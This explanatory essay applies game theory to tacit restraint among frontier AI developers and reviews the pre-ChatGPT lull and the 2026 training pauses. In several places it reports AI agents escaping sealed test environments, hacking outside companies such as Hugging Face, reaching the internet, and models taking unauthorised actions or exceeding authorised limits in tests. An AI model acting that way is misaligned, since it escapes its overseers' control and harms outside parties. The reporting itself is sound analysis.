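# Tacit restraint among competing AI developers during lulls, and why it breaks down

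## How rivals can hold back without agreeing to

Tacit restraint occurs when competitors each pass up a profitable move because the others do too, although none has promised to. For example, firms may keep prices high without forming a cartel, and enemies at war may leave certain weapons unused. The same pattern could arise among frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

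In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace the frontier, which means developing AI no faster than safety work advances. The heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that each firm may keep racing, or developing at full speed, because it expects that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They then ask when profit-seeking firms might slow down anyway, without a government forcing them to.

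Explaining tacit restraint requires some game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. A developer defects when it advances while its rivals hold back. Breakdown occurs when a defection, or the fear of one, leads the other developers to stop holding back.

### What going first brings and what it risks

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit rises with the capability of its own AI and falls with the capability of its rival's. A developer that advances while the others stand still therefore earns more, partly at their expense, and how much more depends on how long its lead lasts. Some people expect that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field) will win a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum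 (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that a thief who copies the leader's model can wipe out the lead, and that a state that fears domination might sabotage the leader's data centres. They write mainly about states, but companies' models can be stolen too, and anything that shortens a company's lead reduces its reward for advancing.

Developers weigh the gain from pressing ahead against the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes two episodes from 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said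 the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Much of the harm in such cases falls on outsiders, and a company that weighs only its own interests will ignore that part. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted society's losses.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below represent how much each developer values each outcome, counting revenue, standing and danger. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

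| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. If B holds back, racing brings A 5 instead of 3; if B races, it brings 1 instead of 0. B can reason the same way, so both race and each gets 1, though both would have preferred 3. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the general condition as an ordering of payoffs, from highest to lowest: racing alone, joint restraint, joint racing, and holding back alone. Theorists often add that taking turns at racing alone must not beat joint restraint. The numbers here meet that condition too, since each developer gets 6 from two rounds of joint restraint but 5 from racing alone in one round and holding back alone in the other.

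Now change one number. Suppose that racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2 to the developer that does it.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A now does best to hold back if B does, but should still race if B races. The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. A developer that races here does so because it fears the other will race. With these payoffs, A should hold back as long as it thinks B is at least as likely to hold back as to race.

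The right remedy depends on which payoff table fits AI developers. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless by itself, because a developer that feels certain its rival will hold back has even more to gain by racing, and only a later penalty can restrain it. In a stag hunt, reassurance is enough, so inspectors, published test results and other ways for developers to see one another's work would provide most of what is needed.

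Axios called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits a stag hunt. In both games, joint restraint is better than joint racing, and holding back alone is the worst outcome. The position is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would rather race alone than share in joint restraint, and the description doesn't cover that preference.

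Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this comparison. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3, as they think advocates of a race see it. After arguing that a decisive advantage is less likely than the advocates suppose, they lower the 4 to a 3 and conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is true only of strict dominance. In their revised table, a developer that races does as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so it still loses nothing by racing. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. Their numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and the ranking depends on how much danger a lone racer brings on itself, about which developers may disagree.

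The situation may also fit neither table. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn higher profits when they advance equally, as long as no disaster occurs. Developers who thought the danger slight would therefore prefer joint racing to joint restraint and would face no dilemma. Joint restraint appeals to developers only because of the danger, and Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both equilibria in some ranges of danger.

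### How repetition can sustain restraint

Both tables describe a single decision, but developers decide again with every training run and release, and each can respond to what its rivals did before. This repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

How much weight a developer gives a rival's response in the next period depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R, δ equals 1/(1 + R), so an interest rate of 10 per cent per period gives a discount factor of about 0.91 (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*). Impatience lowers δ, but a developer will also give the next period less weight if it sees a fair chance of the contest ending before then.

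The simplest strategy that makes use of the future is grim trigger: hold back until a rival defects, then never hold back again. Suppose that B plays it, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. If A holds back forever, it receives 3 in every period:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If A defects now, it receives 5 once. B then races forever, and A's best answer is to race too, for 1 in every later period:

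5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

A does at least as well by holding back if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and hence δ ≥ 0.5.

If A defects, it gets 2 more today and 2 less in every later period. When δ is 0.5, those later losses are worth exactly 2 today, so they cancel the gain. B's threat is believable, at least in theory, because once A races for good, B would get 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so carrying out the threat is in B's interest.

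Ivaldi and colleagues arrive at the same threshold for two firms that share a market at a high price, where a firm that undercuts its rival doubles its profit for one period and then loses all of it in the price war that follows. They use the threshold to measure how hard restraint is to sustain, and the same measure works for AI developers. Circumstances that raise the threshold make restraint harder, because even fairly patient firms will then defect.

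Tit for tat is a more forgiving strategy. A developer starts by holding back, then copies whatever its rival did in the previous period. Against this strategy, A can defect once for 5, hold back and earn 0 in the next period while B retaliates, and then return to 3. A gains 2 in the first period and loses 3 in the second, so defecting gives it no advantage only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ is at least about 0.67. With these payoffs, developers who punish briefly need more patience to sustain restraint than developers who punish forever.

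This kind of restraint requires that the developers not know which period will be their last. If both knew, each would defect in that period because it could not be punished afterward. Each would foresee this and defect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. Developers who expect one of them to win outright at a foreseeable date are in nearly the same position.

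### Possible is not the same as likely

Game theorists have generalised the example into the folk theorem, according to which any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure by itself can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, if the players are patient enough. The theorem's weakness is that it allows so many outcomes. Racing from the first period onward is also an equilibrium, however much the developers value future payoffs, because a developer does best to race if it expects its rival to race in every period. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory offers little help in predicting which equilibrium a given industry will settle into.

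Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, a pair played repeated rounds, and after each round chance decided whether there would be another. The players knew the probability of another round, which serves as the discount factor. By their seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the opening round where joint cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it could not. The threshold therefore matters, but about half the players defected even when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

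One reason is doubt about the other player. The threshold of 0.5 applies when A knows that B is playing grim trigger. If A thinks B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to race from the start, holding back may leave A with 0 in the first period, and A needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 for holding back to be worth the risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when the probability of continuing fell between two such thresholds, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. When the probability was above the higher threshold, 56 per cent cooperated in the seventh game. The table applies their measure of this doubt to the payoffs used here.

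| Discount factor | Value to A of holding back, if B plays grim trigger | Value to A of defecting, if B plays grim trigger | Lowest chance of B playing grim trigger at which A should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | none is high enough |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 6% |

At 0.5, restraint is an equilibrium, but it survives only if A is certain that B will hold back. At 0.9, A should hold back even if it strongly suspects that B will not.

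These laboratory results may apply only partly to AI developers, which have billions at stake and, unlike the players in the experiments, do not see every move their rivals make. The players also had practice, which made them respond more to the prospect of future rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from pooled data that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent lifts cooperation by some 13 percentage points in the first repeated game people play and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Frontier developers are in their first game, and if they resemble the laboratory's beginners, a long future will restrain them less than the theory suggests.

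### How rivals settle on a limit

Developers who would all prefer restraint must still arrive at the same version of it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with the limited wars of the nuclear age in mind. Schelling (1980) defines tacit bargaining as bargaining "in which communication is incomplete or impossible", and extends it to limited competition and to getting along with a neighbour one does not speak to.

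Schelling tried small puzzles on people he could reach. Asked to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner named the same, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where and when to meet a stranger in New York without conferring, more than half picked Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. When pairs had to divide $100 by writing down separate claims, and would get nothing if the claims totaled more than $100, 36 out of 40 people wrote $50. Schelling admits these were informal samples, but they show people finding a common answer far more often than they would by chance. Each person looks for the choice that the other will expect him to expect. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. It stands out because of symmetry or precedent, or because there is only one of it.

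Schelling concludes from this that rivals who cannot negotiate can settle only on terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives them no obvious place to stop. The understanding that kept armies from using gas in the Second World War was largely tacit. Allowing "some gas" would have required them to settle how much, where and against whom, and "no gas" avoided those questions. In the Korean War the limit on weapons ran between atomic weapons and all others, and Schelling thought a tacit limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to keep. He expected restrained competition in every field to depend on similarly distinct limits.

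If he is right, AI developers will find some forms of restraint much easier to share than others. Training models somewhat more slowly than last year is a matter of degree, and no developer could tell whether a rival's "somewhat" matched its own. Not releasing a certain class of model is closer to an all-or-nothing rule like "no gas". The two firms Fudenberg and Koh describe have an easier task than real developers, since both can see exactly how far safety work has advanced and can stop at that point. Real developers have no such visible stopping point unless someone defines one.

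Schelling also suggests that rivals may respect a limit that suits neither of them very well because, once they have broken it, they cannot be sure of finding another in time. He does not promise that tacit bargaining will succeed in any particular case.

### A definition in four conditions

A frontier developer practises tacit restraint when all of the following hold:

1. It could go faster.
2. It would gain by going faster while the others hold back.
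3. It holds back partly because they hold back, and would stop if they stopped.
4. Nobody has agreed to anything.

The gain in the second condition is commercial gain, such as customers, revenue and investors, before the developer subtracts its share of the danger or any losses from its rivals' response. The definition therefore covers restraint in a stag hunt as well as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because in both a developer forgoes this gain partly because of what its rivals do.

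An explicit agreement differs from tacit restraint, even if the resulting behaviour looks the same. Developers who sign a pact have written terms, so they need no focal point and can all recognise a breach. Tacit restraint does not require silence, since developers can talk publicly about slowing down without promising one another anything. Schelling, however, saw tacit and explicit bargaining as two ends of a scale, with many degrees of partial communication between them. Ivaldi and colleagues write that what economists call tacit collusion between firms need not involve any communication, or collusion in the legal sense. What antitrust law counts as an agreement is a separate question.

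Unilateral caution fails the third condition. A developer that withholds a model because it judges the model unsafe, and would do so even if every rival released an equivalent, is not responding to its rivals. Its restraint is more durable than tacit restraint because a rival's defection cannot end it. A company may also hold back partly from caution and partly because its rivals' restraint lets it be cautious without falling behind. This still counts as tacit restraint if the company would stop holding back once its rivals did.

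A developer that is slow only because it can't go faster doesn't meet the first condition. If it has run short of chips or money, or its latest training run has failed, it is already going as fast as it can. It will speed up as soon as the obstacle is gone, whatever its rivals are doing.

All of these can look alike from outside. A lull is a period in which no leading developer is visibly advancing the frontier at full speed, whatever the reason, so it may involve no tacit restraint. To show that it does, an observer would have to know what each developer would have done if its rivals had gone ahead. Companies have reasons not to reveal this. A developer that simply cannot go faster may want to appear responsible, and one that is waiting for its rivals to move may want to look as though it would never move first.

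## Two lulls among AI developers and whether they were restraint

AI developers appear to have held back together from 2021 until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and again from July 2026. Both times a rival eventually pressed ahead, and the others' reactions are evidence of what had been restraining them.

### Chatbots kept back before ChatGPT

In May 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, but did not let the public use it. Kruppa and Schechner (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* that two engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to open its chatbot to outsiders. Executives refused, at least once saying that the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.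 From August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try a few limited demonstrations of LaMDA, but it did not offer wider access that year.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not put it on sale, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).

The lull covered only part of what developers were doing. Internal capability, meaning what a developer's unreleased models can do, rose throughout. Google described PaLM, one of the largest language models of its day, in April 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, seven months before releasing it. Deployed capability, meaning what a developer's released models can do, also rose. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online for Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI opened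 its service to the public in September. But nobody had yet offered the general public a free chatbot good enough for everyday work.

OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT partly out of fear that someone else would move first. Roose (2023), in the New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that OpenAI's executives worried that rivals might upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 came out. In mid-November they told staff to get a chatbot based on an older model ready within about two weeks. ChatGPT contained little new technology. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI was already selling close relatives of that model to software developers. The defection consisted mainly of putting the chatbot on a free web page, which shows that a developer can defect without releasing a more capable model.

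About three weeks later, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the first users on 21 March. Anthropic put Claude on sale on 14 March. Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February, but it was extending OpenAI's advance rather than responding to it, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and Bing Chat ran on an OpenAI model.

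### Why Google and Anthropic had waited

Google's speed in those months shows that it could have moved sooner. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had presented almost two years earlier. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, a technology business column, Siegler (2026) writes that Google should have had a years-long head start because it had developed the underlying technology.

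It is less clear that Google would have gained by moving sooner. Grant and Metz pointed out that a chatbot is poorly suited to advertisements, which brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue in 2021. A company that already handles most of the world's searches may lose money when a user gets a direct answer instead of a page of paid links. As long as no rival offered a good chatbot, Google had little reason to offer one. Once ChatGPT existed, Google stood to lose those users anyway. On this account, Google reacted to a rival's advance, but its earlier delay was not tacit restraint, because that requires resisting a temptation.

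Fear of embarrassment also played a part. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after launching it in November 2022, because it produced convincing falsehoods. Galactica came too late to explain why Google had said no in 2021, but Tay was already well known in the field. Elias (2022) reported for CNBC in *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google faced a greater risk to its reputation than a small start-up did and had to move more conservatively.

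A company that fears criticism for releasing a flawed chatbot may still be watching its rivals, since the first to release one draws most of the criticism. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people would put up with a chatbot that made things up. If Google released Bard because it had learned that a release was safer than it had thought, then it had been cautious because it overestimated the risk, not because its rivals were holding back. Bard came out after ChatGPT, which fits both explanations.

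Another possible explanation is that LaMDA was not finished. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022), the Google paper describing the model, found that making it larger improved the quality of its conversation but did less for its safety and its grasp of facts. Additional training helped with both, though the model still fell short of human performance. This explanation is weaker because Google had not solved the problem before it released Bard, whose first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope. Google's willingness to release had changed more than the technology had. In January 2023, Grant reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products.

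Anthropic fits the definition better. It had a working chatbot and could have been the first to sell one, and it had no agreement with anybody. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the publicly available state of the art had narrowed. This reason depended on what rivals had released, because Claude would have raised the level of what the public could use before ChatGPT came out, but not afterwards. However, Anthropic gave this explanation only when it had a product to sell. Not wanting to start a race is also slightly different from holding back in return for others' restraint, although both reasons lapse once a rival releases a comparable system.

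The period before ChatGPT contains one fairly good case of tacit restraint, by a small company. A much larger company's delay has ordinary commercial explanations.

### Pauses and releases from July to December 2026

The second lull began when OpenAI's models broke out in July 2026. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs in which the models could execute code.

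For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports a second reason, which was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

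Anthropic had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes the pause more narrowly, as affecting the higher-risk environments in which its models practise tasks.

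On 19 August Siegler observed that the frontier seemed to be "sort of paused". The lull ended on 3 September, when OpenAI began to roll out Astra under the name GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*).

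By then OpenAI had stopped training again. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* recounts that an AI agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly sealed environment had found a way onto the web and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI fixed these, cut off internet access for models in training, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, so for three weeks a rival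 that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still on.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

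Meta's course was mixed. In August the payments news site PYMNTS headlined its report on OpenAI's pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. That month Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download, according to the Hindustan Times report *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

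International Business Times Australia concluded that the releases of early October "did not look like a pause", but some of its examples are weak. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released on 7 October, is a small model whose selling point is that it costs about 75 per cent less to run than its predecessor. The GPT-6 interface that OpenAI introduced the same day was a new way to use models, not a new model. Neither necessarily advanced the frontier. Google's releases are stronger evidence. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and claimed first place for the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, in a ranking of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a poor source, so the exact number may be wrong.

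On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of building a language model, when it acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph on the online forum LessWrong. In it, Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values, and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He adds that the decision was not prompted by any incident or credible concern about one.

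The same essay describes two further delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and that it had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model during further testing. Johnson's opening paragraphs don't distinguish the release pause from the six-week delay. Postponing pretraining slows a company's internal capability, but a company that only postpones a release can still use the finished model to build the next one. Anthropic has also limited this slightly with a trial rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails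 in new essay*.

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Developer and what it held back | Dates | Reason the developer gave | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face breach; Astra's hacking ability | Over |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Need for more evidence of alignment | Over |
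| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Incidents reported in late July | Over |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet | Over, but training now runs without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved by 28 September | Model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | October launch dropped |
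| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November | Detection of misuse not good enough | In force |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Higher standard of security and alignment | In force |

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted on 3 December that Anthropic's existing commercial models were still available. Of the training pauses in the table, only Anthropic's was still in effect. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models two months earlier, and Google had been releasing new models.

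The lull, as defined here, was short. For about six weeks, from late July until the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it was plausible that no leading developer was visibly advancing at full speed. After that, the companies paused at different times, and at least one was usually moving ahead.

### Could they have gone faster, and would it have paid?

Siegler lists several unflattering explanations for the August lull. The companies may have run out of computing capacity, or they may have wanted to limit their spending before selling shares to the public. If they had run out of capacity, they were not restraining themselves.

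A shortage of computing power does not explain OpenAI's case well. OpenAI chose not to start a large training run it had planned, and Business Standard reports that it used a vast amount of computing power to have agents attack its own systems. It could have used some of that computing power for training.

Anthropic's delay is harder to judge. The company was not short of money, having raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But one commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether it might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing the original schedule. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a false claim made so publicly. That is a reason to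 doubt deception, but it does not show whether the delay coincided with a gap already in the schedule.

The best evidence that Anthropic gave something up is its own account of how it used the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable, to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. These changes would slow the development of new capabilities even if the gap between training runs would have happened anyway. The evidence for all of them is the company's own word. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up part of the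 lost time.

Going faster would very probably have been profitable, in the narrow commercial sense the definition uses. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, six weeks is almost half of a typical lead.

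Microsoft and Amazon also stayed quiet, but their patience is not evidence of restraint. Siegler notes that the chief executives of both companies had said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and in Anthropic, so they profit when either one advances, and neither was close enough to the frontier to take the lead itself.

Plans to sell shares explain less than they might seem to. Postponing an expensive training run cuts a company's spending for a while, and Anthropic's run was due in the month it went public. But the company had just raised far more than it could need for six weeks of training, and it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to impress the first buyers. At OpenAI, safety concerns may instead have influenced the plans to sell shares. International Business Times Australia reports that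 Altman suggested in September that the company might postpone its sale to concentrate on safety. According to UA.News, critics accuse Anthropic of another commercial motive, wanting to write the industry's rules in its own favour. A delay could help with that by making the company look responsible, but a company that pauses for this reason is not responding to its rivals' restraint either.

### Did any pause depend on what rivals did?

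If each developer had been holding back because the others were, it would have tended to pause after seeing the others pause, and to start again when they did. The dates show little of this pattern.

OpenAI stopped after its models had hacked other companies, and announced the pause on 18 August. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause on 31 August, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. Judging by public statements, OpenAI could not have been counting on Anthropic's pause, and Anthropic could not have known about OpenAI's until 18 August. Employees of rival companies talk to one another and may have known more. But two companies that have similar accidents in the same month will both stop to make repairs, even if neither is watching the other.

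September provides a better test because a rival, Anthropic, released two new models while OpenAI's training was on hold. OpenAI resumed training three days after the second release. It says it did so once it had repaired the weaknesses its agents had found, which fits the dates better than a reaction to Anthropic does. At about the same time, OpenAI was giving up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company hurrying to catch up is unlikely to have done.

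Accidents do not explain everything, however. Johnson writes that models from Google and Meta also escaped from internal test environments over the summer, and Google was rapidly releasing new models by October. Similar accidents led to different behaviour, so each company's judgement of the danger or its position in the market must have mattered too.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the most interesting case because Amodei says that no accident caused it, and because its rivals were not holding back. OpenAI had announced on 23 October that it was training again, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Whenever Anthropic decided to delay, it did not change course after either event. A developer that holds back only as long as its rivals do would have gone ahead with the run. The delay therefore looks like unilateral caution, and the only condition Amodei attached to its length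 supports that reading. Johnson quotes him as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Roger Dearnaley, however, argued in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that the best speed for a company with Anthropic's aims is neither too fast nor slower than everyone else's, and observed that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. The comparison is roughly right. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, and it held back its largest run for longer than that. If Anthropic could delay six weeks only because OpenAI had already lost several, its delay depended on OpenAI's slowness, but hardly on OpenAI's restraint, since OpenAI had stopped to make repairs. Nothing in Amodei's stated reasons confirms that Anthropic's delay depended on OpenAI's.

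How long Anthropic's restraint lasts may therefore depend on its rivals, even if its start did not. Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Johnson takes him to mean that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors overtake it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sceptical about the company's overall record. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside.

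Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself, and Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of how much of the longer wait currently depends on a rule that binds everyone. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first step, so Anthropic may lengthen it alone.

No company had promised another that it would slow down. Siegler found no formal agreement in August. Anthropic and several rivals later signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes as a commitment to police their own models, but the accord is not a promise about pace. The pauses of 2026 therefore resemble tacit restraint in that there was no agreement and, very probably, the companies made a commercial sacrifice. OpenAI could have gone faster,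 and Anthropic says it could have too. But the public record doesn't show that any company paused because a rival had paused, or ended a pause because a rival had moved.

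## How a lull changes the temptation to defect

The grim-trigger calculation assumed the same payoffs in every period. Real competition has quiet and busy periods, and a developer can choose when to defect. Economists have studied this problem in markets where demand rises and falls and a few firms keep prices high without an agreement.

### Why slow business should help

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that firms that tacitly collude often find it harder to hold their prices when business is good. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes their customers, and in a boom there are more customers to take. Its rivals punish it with a price war in later periods, and the cost of that war depends on demand at the time. In the model, demand varies randomly, and a boom today does not make a boom tomorrow any more likely. The expected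 cost of punishment is therefore constant, and only the temptation varies. When business is slow, the gain from undercutting is much smaller than the expected loss, but in a strong enough boom it is larger.

The firms in this model see the state of demand and one another's prices, whereas firms in a rival model by Green and Porter cannot observe a price cut directly.

Many economists had believed the opposite, that price wars break out in recessions. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of the article, found little evidence for this. American car production rose by 45 per cent in 1955 and fell by 44 per cent the next year. The economist Bresnahan had found that car prices in 1955 fitted a model of open competition, while those of 1954 and 1956, when the economy was sluggish, fitted a model of collusion.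 Between 1947 and 1981, the price of cement relative to other goods tended to fall when the economy grew faster. Rotemberg and Saloner did not model the cement industry in detail, so they admit that these figures are not conclusive.

Other evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it also found that prices moved against the business cycle more in industries with high profit margins than in others, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect.

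### A lull and a surge in numbers

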